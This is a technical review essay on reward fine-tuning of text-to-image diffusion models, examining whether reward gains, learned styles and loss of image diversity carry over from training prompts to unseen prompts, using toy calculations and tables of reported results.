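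Phunyaphibarn, Lee and colleagues (2025) show in *Unconditional Priors Matter! Improving Conditional Generation of Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models* that damage to the unprompted prediction also worsens prompted images. They studied generators that other teams had fine-tuned to accept new kinds of input, such as a photograph and a camera angle. Without any input, these models produced much worse images than the models they were fine-tuned from. The team replaced only the unprompted prediction with one from an ordinary Stable Diffusion model, without further training. For Zero-1-to-3, which redraws an object from a new angle, the LPIPS distance to the correct view fell from 0.182 to 0.163 with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and to 0.158 with version 2.1.

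Those models learned from example images rather than a reward, and the damage made their images worse but not necessarily alike. The same replacement would be an easy test for reward-tuned models. If restoring the pretrained unprompted prediction removed the shared style from images for unseen prompts, guidance would be the main route. If the style stayed, it would have to come through the prompted prediction. Neither Black and colleagues nor Phunyaphibarn and colleagues ran this test, so the guidance route is plausible but unconfirmed.

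### Rewards that ignore the prompt

Prompts can also be connected through the reward. If the reward depends only on the image, as the aesthetic predictor's does, the factor exp( r(x) / β ) in the optimum is the same for every prompt. Diffusion models in effect learn the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the image, called the score. Taking this gradient of the optimum gives

∇ₓ log q(x | c) = ∇ₓ log p₀(x | c) + ∇ₓ r(x) / β

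The last term is the correction that fine-tuning has to add, and it does not contain c. A network could therefore fit every training prompt by learning a single correction that ignores the text, and that correction would also apply to toasters. The equation is exact only for finished images. At noisy steps, the right correction also depends on which finished images are still likely, and the prompt affects that. Training may still find a correction that ignores the text, since that would be the simplest solution, but this is untested.

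With a moderate penalty, the optimum still differs between prompts because p₀ does. How much it differs depends on β. Suppose a beautiful painting of a horse is a million times less likely under the prompt "toaster" than a plain photograph of a toaster. At β = 0.1, the two become about equally likely if the painting scores 1.4 points higher, since exp(1.4 / 0.1) is about 1.2 million. Aesthetic scores can rise by more than 1.4 points during training.

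As β goes to zero, the optimum becomes one image for all prompts, provided the pretrained model can produce that image under each of them. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) states this condition explicitly. Random Gaussian steps meet it because they give every image at least a tiny probability under every prompt. *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that the LAION predictor gives high scores to nearly identical images regardless of the prompt.

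A reward function that depends on the prompt weakens the connection between prompts but doesn't necessarily remove it. Suppose the score is the sum of general appeal, a(x), and agreement with the prompt, m(x, c). The correction is then ( ∇ₓ a(x) + ∇ₓ m(x, c) ) / β, and its first term is still the same for every prompt. *TextCraftor* (2024) trained the text encoder on the aesthetic score alone or on PickScore alone, and in both cases the model tended to generate one specific image that the reward function scored highly, even though PickScore takes the prompt into account. Adding a CLIP term that kept images close to their prompts prevented the collapse. Because the encoder was being trained, these results also show that collapse across prompts doesn't require a frozen encoder.

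### A toy calculation

If the gradients from different prompts have a part in common, training on more prompts should change whether the shared part or the prompt-specific part dominates the average gradient. To illustrate with invented lengths, suppose each prompt's gradient is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and an independent part of length 2 that points in a random direction. Averaging over N prompts leaves the shared part at length 1, but the independent parts mostly cancel, leaving a length of about 2/√N.

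The effect of one step on a prompt is the dot product of the average gradient and that prompt's own gradient. This is 1 on average for an unseen prompt and 1 + 4/N for a training prompt, because the independent part of a training prompt's gradient has weight 1/N in the average gradient.

| Training prompts | Shared part | Independent part | Effect on a training prompt | Effect on an unseen prompt |
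|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 45 | 1 | 0.30 | 1.09 | 1 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 1 |

Adding prompts therefore reduces the effect on the training prompts until it nearly equals the effect on unseen prompts, which does not shrink. If the optimizer also scales every update to the same length, the effect on an unseen prompt rises with N, from 0.45 for one training prompt to 0.96 for 45 and nearly 1 for 400. Black and colleagues capped the length of the gradient and used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales it, so their training may have been closer to this case.

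Most of the cancellation has happened by 45 prompts, when the independent part makes up only about 8 percent of the average gradient's squared length. On these assumptions, training on a short list of animals would produce a poor generator because it trains a common style very efficiently, not because the model memorizes the 45 subjects.

The shared part probably differs between subjects. Suppose half of its squared length is common to all prompts and half only to animal prompts, so each component has a length of 0.71. Training on animals keeps both components, so the effect is 1 on an unseen animal and 0.5 on a toaster, whether the training list has 45 animal names or 400.

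Now suppose the list covers ten kinds of subject equally, each with its own component of length 0.71. The average of these ten components has a length of 0.22. The effect on an unseen animal falls to 0.55, while the component common to all prompts stays at 0.71. A broader list should cancel changes that suit only animals and keep those common to all prompts. If the reward function gives higher scores to glowing paintings of any subject, broader prompts would not remove the glow. Testing this prediction requires lists that differ in variety as well as length.

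### Where the independence assumption fails

Related prompts do not have independent gradients. If the parts treated as independent have a correlation of 0.1 between any two prompts, their average no longer shrinks toward zero as prompts are added. Its length is 0.69 for 45 prompts and 0.64 for 400, compared with 0.30 and 0.10 without the correlation. Adding more prompts with the same correlation cannot bring the length below 0.63, and this remainder acts as another shared part.

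Adding reworded versions of a prompt helps even less. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) measured an average cosine similarity of 0.543 between the gradients for different wordings in a Llama language model with about a billion weights. The cosine is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. If 45 wordings had gradients of equal length and this similarity, their average would be 74 percent as long as a single gradient, compared with 15 percent for unrelated gradients. Image generators may behave differently, but counting paraphrases as separate prompts would probably overstate the variety of a prompt list.

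A single dot product can also miss conflicts. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) trained a language model on several subjects and found that the full gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed nearly unrelated throughout, yet performance in mathematics dropped later in training. The paper attributes the drop to interference in particular parts of the network, which a comparison of the full gradients misses. Two image prompts could likewise appear unrelated overall but conflict in the layers that set the background.

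The toy calculation also assumes that the gradients stay fixed, but they change as the images change during training. There is some reassurance for language models, where Ren and Sutherland found that the relative influence of one input on another stays roughly stable during fine-tuning (cited in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better*, 2025). This result may not hold for a collapsing generator, because its images change drastically in a short time.

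### Improvement on prompts that never succeeded

In Black and colleagues' first experiments, the model started with a success rate of zero on some of its training prompts, including "a dolphin riding a bike", which later improved. They argue that this prompt would probably never have improved if they had trained on it alone, because there would have been no reward signal. They credit the improvement to learning that transferred from other prompts.

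The example is suggestive but not conclusive, because the reward was graded. A dolphin near a bicycle could have scored higher than a dolphin in the sea, although neither was riding. DDPO rescales rewards for each prompt, so even small differences between failures could have guided the training. A run on the dolphin prompt alone would have tested the claim, but Black and colleagues do not report one.

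Zhang and Liu provide stronger evidence. They tested a public version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that another team had trained with Flow-GRPO, which adapts GRPO to flow models. These models turn noise into images much as diffusion models do. The reward used an object detector to check the number, color and position of the objects. None of the 553 test prompts was among the model's 33,199 training prompts, so any improvement on them had to come through the shared weights.

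One hundred of the test prompts specified a spatial relation, such as "a cup left of an umbrella". The base model failed all 32 attempts on 31 of them. The tuned model solved all 31, with an average success rate of 93 percent. The base model still hadn't solved 11 of the 31 after 128 attempts, and the tuned model succeeded on those 92 percent of the time. The tuned model's success rate varied little with how well the base model had done on a relation prompt. It was 91 percent on prompts the base model had solved once or twice in 32 attempts, and 95 percent on those it had solved 9 to 16 times.

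The base model had more trouble arranging the objects than drawing them. On the 31 prompts, 28 percent of its images contained both objects. Of the images with both objects, only 5 percent had the right arrangement, compared with 98 percent after training. Zhang and Liu suggest that the relation word had little effect on the layout in any of the relation prompts. Successes on some prompts could then correct this fault for all of them. In the terms of the toy calculation, the shared part of the gradient was large.

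Some failures were specific to a word. The base model drew "a purple bear" as a toy, which the detector classed as a teddy bear, and the tuned model did the same after training on other prompts.

Zhang and Liu also trained their own model on relation prompts using 60 kinds of object, holding back another 20. After 78,000 images, its success rate had risen from 17 to 53 percent on test prompts where both objects had appeared in training, and from 17 to 40 percent where neither had. Nine of the 59 test prompts with familiar objects had never been used in training, and the model succeeded on them at the same 53 percent rate as on the other fifty. The toy calculation also predicts that, with more than 10,000 training prompts, training on a particular prompt should make almost no difference, while training on related prompts should still matter. The result comes from one run, and its gains had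 stalled by 95,000 images for reasons the team could not explain.

A KL penalty also seems to limit how much images change for prompts outside the training set, because the weights are shared. The Flow-GRPO team released a version trained without the penalty, and Zhang and Liu found that it gave every image for their held-out prompts the same pale background, which the reward did not require. The version trained with the penalty apparently changed less on these prompts, although the penalty was computed only on training prompts.

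## Do reward gains carry over to unseen prompts?

If training on some prompts changes the images for others, it should also change the rewards those images receive. Six studies from 2023 to 2025 tested this, mostly after training on short lists of prompts. Their test prompts range from the name of an animal not used in training to the elaborate captions people type into image generators. Where the studies give numbers, the average reward on unseen prompts nearly always rose, though usually by less than on the training prompts.

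### From a single prompt

Fan and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Stable Diffusion v1.5 on each of four prompts, including "a green colored rabbit", with ImageReward as the reward and 20,000 images per run. They report that the tuned models also followed several unseen prompts, which named new objects, better than the original model did. Their evidence is sample images without scores. One of the original model's mistakes was putting the rabbit in front of a green background instead of making the rabbit green. A model that learns to avoid this mistake for rabbits could plausibly avoid it for cats too, but sample images can't show how often it does.

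A single prompt can also provide too little feedback. Black and colleagues argued that "a dolphin riding a bike" improved only because the model was learning from other prompts, but they did not report a run on that prompt alone. *DiffExp* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports one, using DDPO with ImageReward as the reward. The model never produced an image with a bicycle, and it changed the style of the pictures without making them match the prompt any better. This supports Black and colleagues' claim about transfer, although the two teams used different rewards and slightly different versions of Stable Diffusion.

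Making the images generated during training more varied can also lead to a first success. Chae and colleagues did this by keeping the guidance weight very low in the early denoising steps before raising it to the usual level, and by increasing the emphasis on one random word of the prompt by up to 20 percent. Emphasizing "bike", for example, makes a bicycle more likely to appear. With these changes, the model improved on the dolphin prompt when trained on that prompt alone.

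### New animals and everyday objects

In 2023, Black and colleagues tested prompts close to the training list. They trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 with the aesthetic reward on 45 animal names and, during training, tracked the average reward on 38 other animals and 50 objects, such as a toaster or a chair. They reported that the gain carried over very well to the new animals and less well to the objects, but they showed this only as curves, without numbers in the text. They had thought fine-tuning would more likely affect only the training prompts. They compared the result with language models that were taught to follow instructions almost entirely in English but also improved in other languages.

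This order matches the toy calculation, in which training on animals affects other animals more than it affects toasters. But the reward function could also explain the order. If the aesthetic predictor scores the best pictures of chairs lower than the best pictures of foxes, the reward for chairs would rise less even if the style carried over completely. Training a second model on the 50 objects would show how far their scores can rise. Clark and colleagues reported a bug in DDPO's original aesthetic runs. If these curves come from the same code, their order is more reliable than their heights.

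Prabhudesai and colleagues report two experiments with Stable Diffusion v1.5. In the first, they trained on 50 animal names with the aesthetic reward and tested on new animals. In the second, they used HPSv2 as the reward and took 3,200 prompts from its dataset, which has four styles. They randomly chose 600 prompts per style for training and kept 200 per style for testing. They compared AlignProp with DDPO and with reward-weighted regression (RWR), which repeats ordinary diffusion training but gives more weight to images with a higher reward. The table shows the average rewards after 100 epochs.

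| Prompts | Untuned model | RWR | DDPO | AlignProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, training | 5.73 | 6.21 | 7.18 | 8.94 |
| Animals, unseen | 5.64 | 6.04 | 6.82 | 8.71 |
| HPSv2, training | 2.74 | 2.81 | 2.87 | 3.30 |
| HPSv2, unseen | 2.86 | 2.91 | 2.93 | 3.32 |

The gains are more informative than the raw scores. AlignProp gained 3.21 points on the training animals and 3.07 on the new ones, so 96 percent of the gain carried over. The share was 81 percent for DDPO and 83 percent for RWR.

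On the HPSv2 prompts, every method scored higher on unseen prompts than on training prompts, but so did the untuned model, by 0.12. Once the untuned model's scores are subtracted, 82 percent of AlignProp's gain and 54 percent of DDPO's carried over. DDPO's gains were so small (0.13 on training prompts and 0.07 on unseen prompts) that rounding alone could put its share anywhere from 43 to 67 percent.

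Gains from the list of 2,400 prompts therefore did not carry over more completely than gains from the list of 50. This does not fit the toy calculation, in which the advantage of the training prompts almost disappears when the list is long. But the experiments also use different rewards, and a new animal name resembles the other animal names more than one HPSv2 prompt resembles another.

The animal scores rule out the most extreme collapse, in which a model returns the same picture for every prompt. Such a model would have the same aesthetic score on both lists, but AlignProp's two scores differ by 0.23, compared with 0.09 for the untuned model. These scores don't show whether AlignProp lost variety in milder ways.

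Chae and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on the usual 45 animal names with the aesthetic reward, using DDPO and AlignProp, each with and without their own more varied sampling. With both methods, the varied sampling led to higher rewards on six unseen animals (hippopotamus, snail, crocodile, cheetah, lobster and octopus). They plot the results as curves, and each point averages only 60 images, 10 per animal.

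Varied sampling also reached the same reward on the training prompts with about 20 percent fewer images. Its higher reward on unseen animals could therefore come from faster training rather than better generalization. Comparing models with the same training reward would separate these two effects.

### New words in a familiar template

Hu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 on lists of 40 or 45 prompts that followed a template, then tested it on new prompts with the same template. CLIPScore was both the training reward and the test score. They generated 1,600 images for the test.

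| Template | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | DDPO | B²-DiffuRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and activity | 0.3515 | 0.3698 | 0.3748 |
| Color and fruit or vegetable | 0.3168 | 0.3175 | 0.3252 |
| Two objects and their position | 0.2977 | 0.3134 | 0.3183 |

DDPO gained 0.018 on animals with activities and 0.016 on pairs of objects, but less than 0.001 on colored fruit and vegetables. B²-DiffuRL, which compares images that share their early denoising steps, gained more on all three templates, including 0.008 on the fruit and vegetables.

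DDPO's gain of 0.0007 on the color template is probably indistinguishable from zero. If the scores of individual images had a standard deviation of 0.04, an invented but modest figure, the average of 1,600 independent images would have a standard error of 0.001, more than the gain itself. The team trained with three random seeds but reports no spread for these averages.

The gain may be missing because colors depend on the object, and learning to draw a purple grape may not help with a yellow pepper. But B²-DiffuRL improved on the same test prompts, so the training prompts must have contained something that could carry over. DDPO either failed to learn it or offset it with other changes to the images. The training scores appear only as curves, so it is hard to tell whether DDPO learned little or learned things that applied only to the training prompts.

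DDPO lost the most diversity, measured by inception score, on the color template, which also had the smallest reward gain. With only three templates, this could be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to use the reward on unseen prompts to judge variety.

Chae and colleagues changed both the animal and the activity. They trained on the 135 combinations of animals and activities with PickScore as the reward, then tested on prompts such as "a snail playing soccer", which paired their six new animals with three new activities (doing laundry, driving a car and playing soccer). Varied sampling again led to higher rewards than plain DDPO or AlignProp. Black and colleagues had already shown sample images for "a duck taking an exam", an activity that was not among the three their model was trained on, but they gave no scores for new activities.

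### From animal names to complex prompts

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a much larger step, from single words to full captions. In *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*, they trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on the 45 animal names and tested it on 500 complex prompts from Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore. The paper shows sample images for prompts such as "fantasy castle on a hilltop" and "a panda riding a motorcycle".

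Their method, TailorPO, starts from one unfinished image and generates two candidates for the next denoising step. For each candidate, the network predicts the finished image, and the reward function scores that prediction. Training then makes the better candidate more probable. A variant called TailorPO-G first uses the gradient of the reward to raise the better candidate's score further. The team compared TailorPO and TailorPO-G with DDPO, and with D3PO and SPO, two earlier methods that learn from pairs of better and worse images.

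The next table lists gains on the training animals first, then on the complex prompts. The team apparently trained a separate model for each reward. Compressibility is the negative file size, so a gain means smaller files.

| Method | Aesthetic | ImageReward | HPSv2 | PickScore | Compressibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned score | 5.79 / 5.69 | 0.65 / −0.04 | 27.51 / 25.79 | 20.20 / 17.74 | −105.5 / −99.0 |
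| DDPO | +0.78 / +0.25 | +0.34 / +0.10 | +0.49 / +0.45 | +0.04 / 0.00 | +68.1 / +49.0 |
| D3PO | +0.67 / +0.45 | +0.30 / +0.15 | +0.29 / +0.30 | +0.20 / +0.03 | +76.2 / +60.0 |
| SPO | +0.10 / +0.10 | +0.30 / +0.19 | +0.37 / +0.49 | +0.18 / −0.58 | – |
| TailorPO | +0.87 / +0.57 | +0.55 / +0.15 | +0.86 / +0.85 | +0.14 / +0.11 | +98.8 / +91.6 |
| TailorPO-G | +1.17 / +0.76 | +0.61 / +0.29 | +0.52 / +0.46 | +0.48 / +0.19 | – |

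The share of the gain that carried over to unseen prompts depended strongly on the reward. With HPSv2, the gain on complex prompts was at least 88 percent of the gain on animals for every method. With ImageReward, it was between 27 and 63 percent. With compressibility, it was 72 percent for DDPO and 93 percent for TailorPO. Results with PickScore were erratic, and SPO's model scored 0.58 lower on the complex prompts than the untuned model. This is the only clear case in the table where training on animals reduced the reward on unseen prompts.

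These differences would make sense if changes in style carried over more easily than improvements in content. File size doesn't depend on the prompt. HPSv2 takes the prompt into account, but Clark and colleagues found that training on it made pictures more colorful and less photorealistic, changes that are possible with any subject. ImageReward depends more on whether the picture shows what the prompt describes. The untuned model scored 0.69 lower on the complex prompts than on the animals, probably because it left things out. Training on single animals gives no feedback about combining several things in one picture.

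The aesthetic reward fits this explanation less well. It doesn't depend on the prompt, yet only about a third of DDPO's gain and two thirds of TailorPO's carried over. This and the weaker gains on everyday objects suggest that part of the learned style may suit animals in particular.

Ren and colleagues also trained on 4,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic with the same settings, and again tested on 500 prompts from that dataset. They do not say whether they used the same 500 test prompts in both experiments. If they did, comparing the two experiments shows the effect of training on a list of animals instead of prompts like those in the test.

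Training on the 45 animal prompts gave higher aesthetic rewards on the complex prompts than training on the 4,000 complex prompts did (6.26 versus 6.05 for TailorPO, and 6.45 versus 6.24 for TailorPO-G). Training on the complex prompts gave higher ImageReward scores (0.38 versus 0.11 for TailorPO, and 0.38 versus 0.25 for TailorPO-G). In 10,000 training images, each animal prompt is used about 220 times, and each complex prompt only two or three times. A short, uniform list thus seems to train a general style efficiently, while learning to follow complex prompts requires feedback on them.

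Chae and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 with AlignProp on 58 prompts from DrawBench, a benchmark of difficult prompts that includes contradictory and unusual requests. They then tested it on 150 difficult prompts from another benchmark, Parti. The reward combined HPS, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor. On the Parti prompts, varied sampling led to a higher combined reward than plain AlignProp, with fewer training images.

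The paper shows only the curve for the combined reward, which does not separate style from content. The distinction matters for these prompts because, when one of the DrawBench training prompts asked for a magnifying glass over a page of a Batman comic, plain AlignProp overfitted to "Batman" and ignored the magnifying glass.

### Higher rewards without better images

The compressibility results show a large reward gain on unseen prompts without an improvement in the images. On the 500 complex prompts, TailorPO reduced the average file size from 99 to about 7, apparently in kilobytes. Images that small have presumably lost most of the setting their prompts describe, such as the hilltop around a castle. Ren and colleagues include sample images in which DDPO, D3PO and their own methods all produce blank backgrounds under this reward, which they describe as a form of reward hacking.

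For the other rewards, Ren and colleagues take the higher scores on complex prompts as a sign that the model is not overfitting to simple prompts. The scores do show that training affects prompts beyond the animals. But a model can also overfit to the reward function, and a style that raises the score on every prompt would look like good generalization in this test.

Scoring images from unseen prompts with a measure not used in training would be a partial check. All six studies include such a measure, but none clearly applies it to unseen prompts.

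| Method | Second measure | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPOK | Aesthetic score, human raters | Training prompts |
| DDPO | Aesthetic score after training on ImageReward | Training prompts |
| AlignProp | Human raters | Not stated |
| B²-DiffuRL | Human raters | Not stated |
| DiffExp | ImageReward after training on aesthetic score or PickScore | Not stated |
| TailorPO | Other reward models, human raters | Training prompts |

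The prompts for TailorPO's other reward models are probably the animal prompts, because the untuned model's scores are identical to its scores on those.

Chae and colleagues found that varied sampling also led to higher ImageReward scores when they trained on the aesthetic score or PickScore. They argue that the images therefore improved in overall quality and the model did not merely exploit the training reward. Results from Ren and colleagues weaken this argument. Training TailorPO-G on the aesthetic reward, which ignores the prompt, raised ImageReward from 0.65 to 1.04, while training on ImageReward itself raised it to 1.26. Training without feedback about the prompt thus achieved almost two thirds of the gain from training directly on ImageReward, which depends on the prompt. The untuned model could presumably already draw most of the animals, so the pictures could mainly improve by becoming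 more attractive.

A drop in the second measure is more informative. Training TailorPO-G on HPSv2 lowered the aesthetic score from 5.79 to 5.45 and PickScore from 20.20 to 20.04, but raised ImageReward to 0.92. HPSv2 was also the reward whose gains carried over most completely to the complex prompts, so even where transfer looked strongest, the measures give conflicting evidence about whether the images improved.

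Some gains in ImageReward have little to do with general appeal. Fan and colleagues also trained one model on 104 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and another on 183 DrawBench prompts. ImageReward rose from 0.22 to 0.55 on the captions and from 0.13 to 0.58 on the DrawBench prompts, but the aesthetic score rose by only 0.04 both times. Most of the improvement was probably in content, or at least not in the kind of style that the aesthetic predictor rewards. Fan and colleagues measured these gains on the training prompts, so whether such gains carry over to unseen prompts remains open.

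Human raters compared images from untuned Stable Diffusion with images from AlignProp trained on HPSv2. They preferred AlignProp's images for quality in 79 percent of 500 responses and for agreement with the prompt in 66 percent. Prabhudesai and colleagues do not specify whether the images were for training prompts or unseen ones. The larger preference for quality suggests that training changed the general look of the images more than their content, even though HPSv2 takes the prompt into account.

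A simple experiment could separate style from content without human raters. Score each unseen image once with its own prompt c and once with an unrelated prompt c̃. If the reward is roughly the sum of general appeal and agreement with the prompt, a more attractive style raises both scores equally, and the difference

r(x, c) − r(x, c̃)

increases only if the image matches its own prompt better than before. None of the six papers reports this comparison. Zhang and Liu avoided the problem by using an object detector to check what the images showed.

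Even this comparison would not detect a loss of variety, because it averages the scores of individual images. Thirty-two copies of one castle image get the same average as 32 different castle images that score equally well.

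## Do shared styles and lost variety carry over?

A shared style can be visible in one image from each of several prompts, but seeing a loss of variety within a prompt takes several images of that prompt. Papers on reward fine-tuning often illustrate unseen prompts with one image each, so there is much more evidence about style than about variety.

### New subjects in the learned style

Black and colleagues show images that two DDPO models generated for unseen prompts. The aesthetic model generates new animals and everyday objects, and the prompt-matching model generates new combinations of subjects and activities.

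Black and colleagues' project page lists twelve new prompts for the prompt-matching model. Some change only the animal ("a capybara washing dishes") or only the activity ("a duck taking an exam"). Others change both ("a giraffe playing basketball") or replace the animal with an object ("an apple playing soccer"). For each prompt, the page shows images from three stages of training, starting with the untuned model. All three use the same random seed, so the differences between them come from training.

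Black and colleagues present these images as successful generalization. For the aesthetic model, training had mainly turned naturalistic pictures of animals into artistic drawings. The untuned model could presumably already draw a toaster, and the aesthetic predictor does not measure whether the picture shows one, so the effect that carried over to toasters must have been mostly the artistic style. Someone who wants more attractive pictures of everything would call that a success, but someone who typed "toaster" and expected an ordinary photograph would find the style unwanted.

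The images for new activities are harder to interpret. If the duck taking an exam is a cartoon, the unintended cartoon style of the training images may have carried over. But ducks taking exams are probably more common in the pretraining data as cartoons than as photographs, so a model could draw a cartoon because it had become better at following the prompt. Everyday objects such as toasters and chairs are a better test because they are common in photographs.

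Results on the project page also suggest that style generalizes further than content. The aesthetic model generalized to everyday objects "to a slightly lesser extent" than to new animals, while the prompt-matching model generalized to inanimate objects to a "much more limited extent". The comparison is loose, because a picture of an apple playing soccer is harder to make than an attractive picture of a toaster.

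### Styles that override the prompt

Clark and colleagues trained DRaFT on the 45 animal names with HPSv2, which favors colorful and less photorealistic pictures. They report that the model "learns a style that generalizes well to other prompts".

One of their baselines helps explain how a style learned from animals can suit other subjects. They searched for the prompt wording that would give the untuned model the highest aesthetic score, and the best wording asked for a "stunning beautiful oil painting" of the animal, with cinematic lighting and golden hour light. Apart from the animal's name, nothing in this wording is specific to animals. A tuned model may behave as if a similar phrase had been added to every prompt, including prompts for objects such as toasters.

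Clark and colleagues also describe a case in which the learned style was clearly unwanted, because the prompt asked for a different one. They trained a model on the much larger HPSv2 prompt set, with a reward that combined HPSv2, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor. The model sometimes produced detailed images even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing, which they call over-generalization. They give examples but don't report how often this happened.

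Prompts for photographs may be another such case. When Clark and colleagues trained on prompts from Pick-a-Pic and tested on the HPSv2 benchmark, the reward rose by 0.07 for animation, concept art and paintings but by only 0.05 for photographs. A painterly style that spread to photographs could cause this gap, because the HPSv2 score depends on the prompt and might be lower for a painting when the prompt is for a photograph. The gap could also arise if the style did not spread to photographs and so did not raise their scores.

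### How much the sample images can prove

Black and colleagues picked their checkpoints by eye and don't explain how they chose the sample images. Researchers illustrating generalization tend to pick images in which the effect of training is visible and the subject is still correct, which leaves out prompts where nothing changed or the model lost the subject. The images show that a style can spread to unseen prompts, but not how often it does or how strong it usually is.

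Clark and colleagues also publish sets of uncurated samples. They describe the models behind two of these sets, trained on HPSv2 and PickScore, as overfit to the reward, with less diversity and photorealism. They don't measure this decline or say whether they mean diversity among images from the same prompt or across different prompts. For a third set, made with the combined reward, they reduced the LoRA weights to 75 percent of their trained values to limit overfitting.

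Two results that don't depend on selected images give better evidence that a style spreads. When Ren and colleagues used DDPO with a reward for small files, training on animals cut the average file size on complex prompts by about half, which directly measures how far the plainer style had spread. Zhang and Liu found the same pale background in every held-out image from a model trained without a KL penalty.

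A shared style can carry over to unseen prompts, but it may not reduce variety, because the untuned model may also have a common style. If photographs of cats and toasters become paintings of cats and toasters, the average distance between images from different prompts could stay the same. It falls only if the paintings resemble one another more than the photographs did. An identical pale background probably makes images more alike, but we would have to measure the distances to know whether artistic drawings do too.

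### From a shared style to less variety

A style that spreads to a new prompt can also reduce variety within that prompt. Suppose x is a list of numbers describing an image's features, c is the prompt and s is the style. The variance of the images for one prompt then splits into two parts:

Var(x | c) = E[ Var(x | c, s) ] + Var( E[x | c, s] )

The first term is the variety among images in the same style, such as differences in pose and viewpoint. The second is the variety from using more than one style. If a tuned model draws all its images in the same style, the second term falls to zero.

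The size of this loss depends on how varied the styles were before training. Suppose the untuned model produces photographs with probability p and drawings otherwise, and the average photograph is a distance d from the average drawing. The second term is then p(1 − p)d², which is 0.25d² if half the images are photographs but only about 0.02d² if 98 percent are. A new style would therefore remove a lot of variety for the prompt "castle" if the untuned model often made both photographs and fantasy art for it, but very little for "toaster" if the model nearly always made photographs.

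The first term may also shrink on unseen prompts, but the style alone does not determine whether it does. If training taught the model to draw every cat curled up asleep, that pose could hardly carry over to images of toasters, but centering the subject on an empty background could carry over to almost anything. To measure this loss of variety, researchers need to compare several images for each unseen prompt.

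### Diversity measurements and the prompts behind them

Three studies of methods for preserving diversity report measurements after reward fine-tuning. Only one of their experiments appears to use held-out prompts.

| Experiment | Training prompts | Prompts for measuring diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Barceló and colleagues | None (generator of faces) | None |
| Lee and colleagues | 40 animals | Apparently the same 40 animals |
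| Kang and colleagues, aesthetic reward | 45 animals | The same 45 animals |
| Kang and colleagues, HPSv2 | A list of 3,200, minus 48 held back | Probably the 48 held back |

#### Faces without prompts

*Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning* (Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar, 2024) uses a diffusion model that generates faces without a text prompt, so its results can't show whether collapse spreads from one prompt to another. They do cleanly measure the loss of variety between random seeds, because differences between prompts can't obscure it.

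They measured diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different images a set contains. The calculation starts from a matrix of similarities between all pairs of n images. If λᵢ are the eigenvalues of that matrix divided by n, the score is

V = exp( −Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ )

The score is 1 if all the images are identical and n if they have nothing in common. Barceló and colleagues computed it from the CLIP representations of 2,142 faces.

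Their method, hierarchical reward fine-tuning (HRF), leaves the earliest denoising steps out of most of the training. It adds noise to a finished image to return it to an intermediate step, generates several new versions from there, and applies DDPO only to the steps after that point. The new versions share their overall structure, so training mostly changes the details. The variant HRF-D chooses the starting step automatically, favoring steps where the reward changes a lot but the image stays close to the original.

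| Measure | Base model | DDPO | HRF | HRF-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score after aesthetic training | 5.11 | 5.55 | 5.18 | 5.41 |
| Vendi score after aesthetic training | 10.34 | 4.55 | 9.89 | 9.59 |
| Vendi score after compressibility training | 10.34 | 13.04 | 11.92 | 12.80 |
| Vendi score after incompressibility training | 10.34 | 8.63 | 9.84 | 10.30 |

With the aesthetic reward, DDPO reduced the effective number of different faces by more than half. In a plot of 1,000 samples, its faces clustered around the highest-scoring face from the base model. The theory predicts this clustering when a reward dominates and training concentrates on the best available image.

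Barceló and colleagues say that their method preserves diversity while achieving similar rewards. This is misleading for HRF with the aesthetic reward, because HRF achieved only 16 percent of DDPO's gain in reward and might have preserved variety by changing the model very little. HRF-D supports the claim better, with 68 percent of DDPO's gain in reward and only 13 percent of DDPO's loss in Vendi score.

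A higher diversity score is not necessarily better. With the compressibility reward, DDPO raised the Vendi score from 10.34 to 13.04 while reducing the average file size by more than two thirds. Barceló and colleagues point out that a higher score can mean images have moved outside the original range of faces. The result also shows that removing detail does not always make images more alike by this measure, so we can't infer a loss of variety from simpler images alone.

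#### Forty animals

Lee and colleagues name no test prompts other than the 40 animals they used for training with the aesthetic reward, so their diversity results probably aren't evidence about whether lost variety carries over to unseen prompts.

Their method, diffusion alignment as variational expectation-maximization (DAV), alternates between searching for good images and training on them. During the search, the sampler generates several candidates at each denoising step and uses the reward to choose among them. The training step then makes the paths to the chosen images more probable by minimizing

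L = E[ −Σₜ log pθ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) ]

where the average runs over the paths found by the search. This loss becomes large if the model gives a very low probability to any of those paths, so it discourages the model from dropping one kind of good image in favor of another. The usual reinforcement learning objective has no such safeguard, because it learns from images that the model still produces. A variant, DAV-KL, adds a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model.

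Lee and colleagues compared DAV with DDPO, DRaFT and TDPO, a policy gradient method designed to reduce overoptimization. They also tested DAS, which searches for good images without changing the model's weights. The LPIPS figures are average distances between all images, regardless of which animal they show.

| Method | Aesthetic score | LPIPS diversity | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
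| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| TDPO | 6.78 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV-KL | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| DAS (search only) | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |

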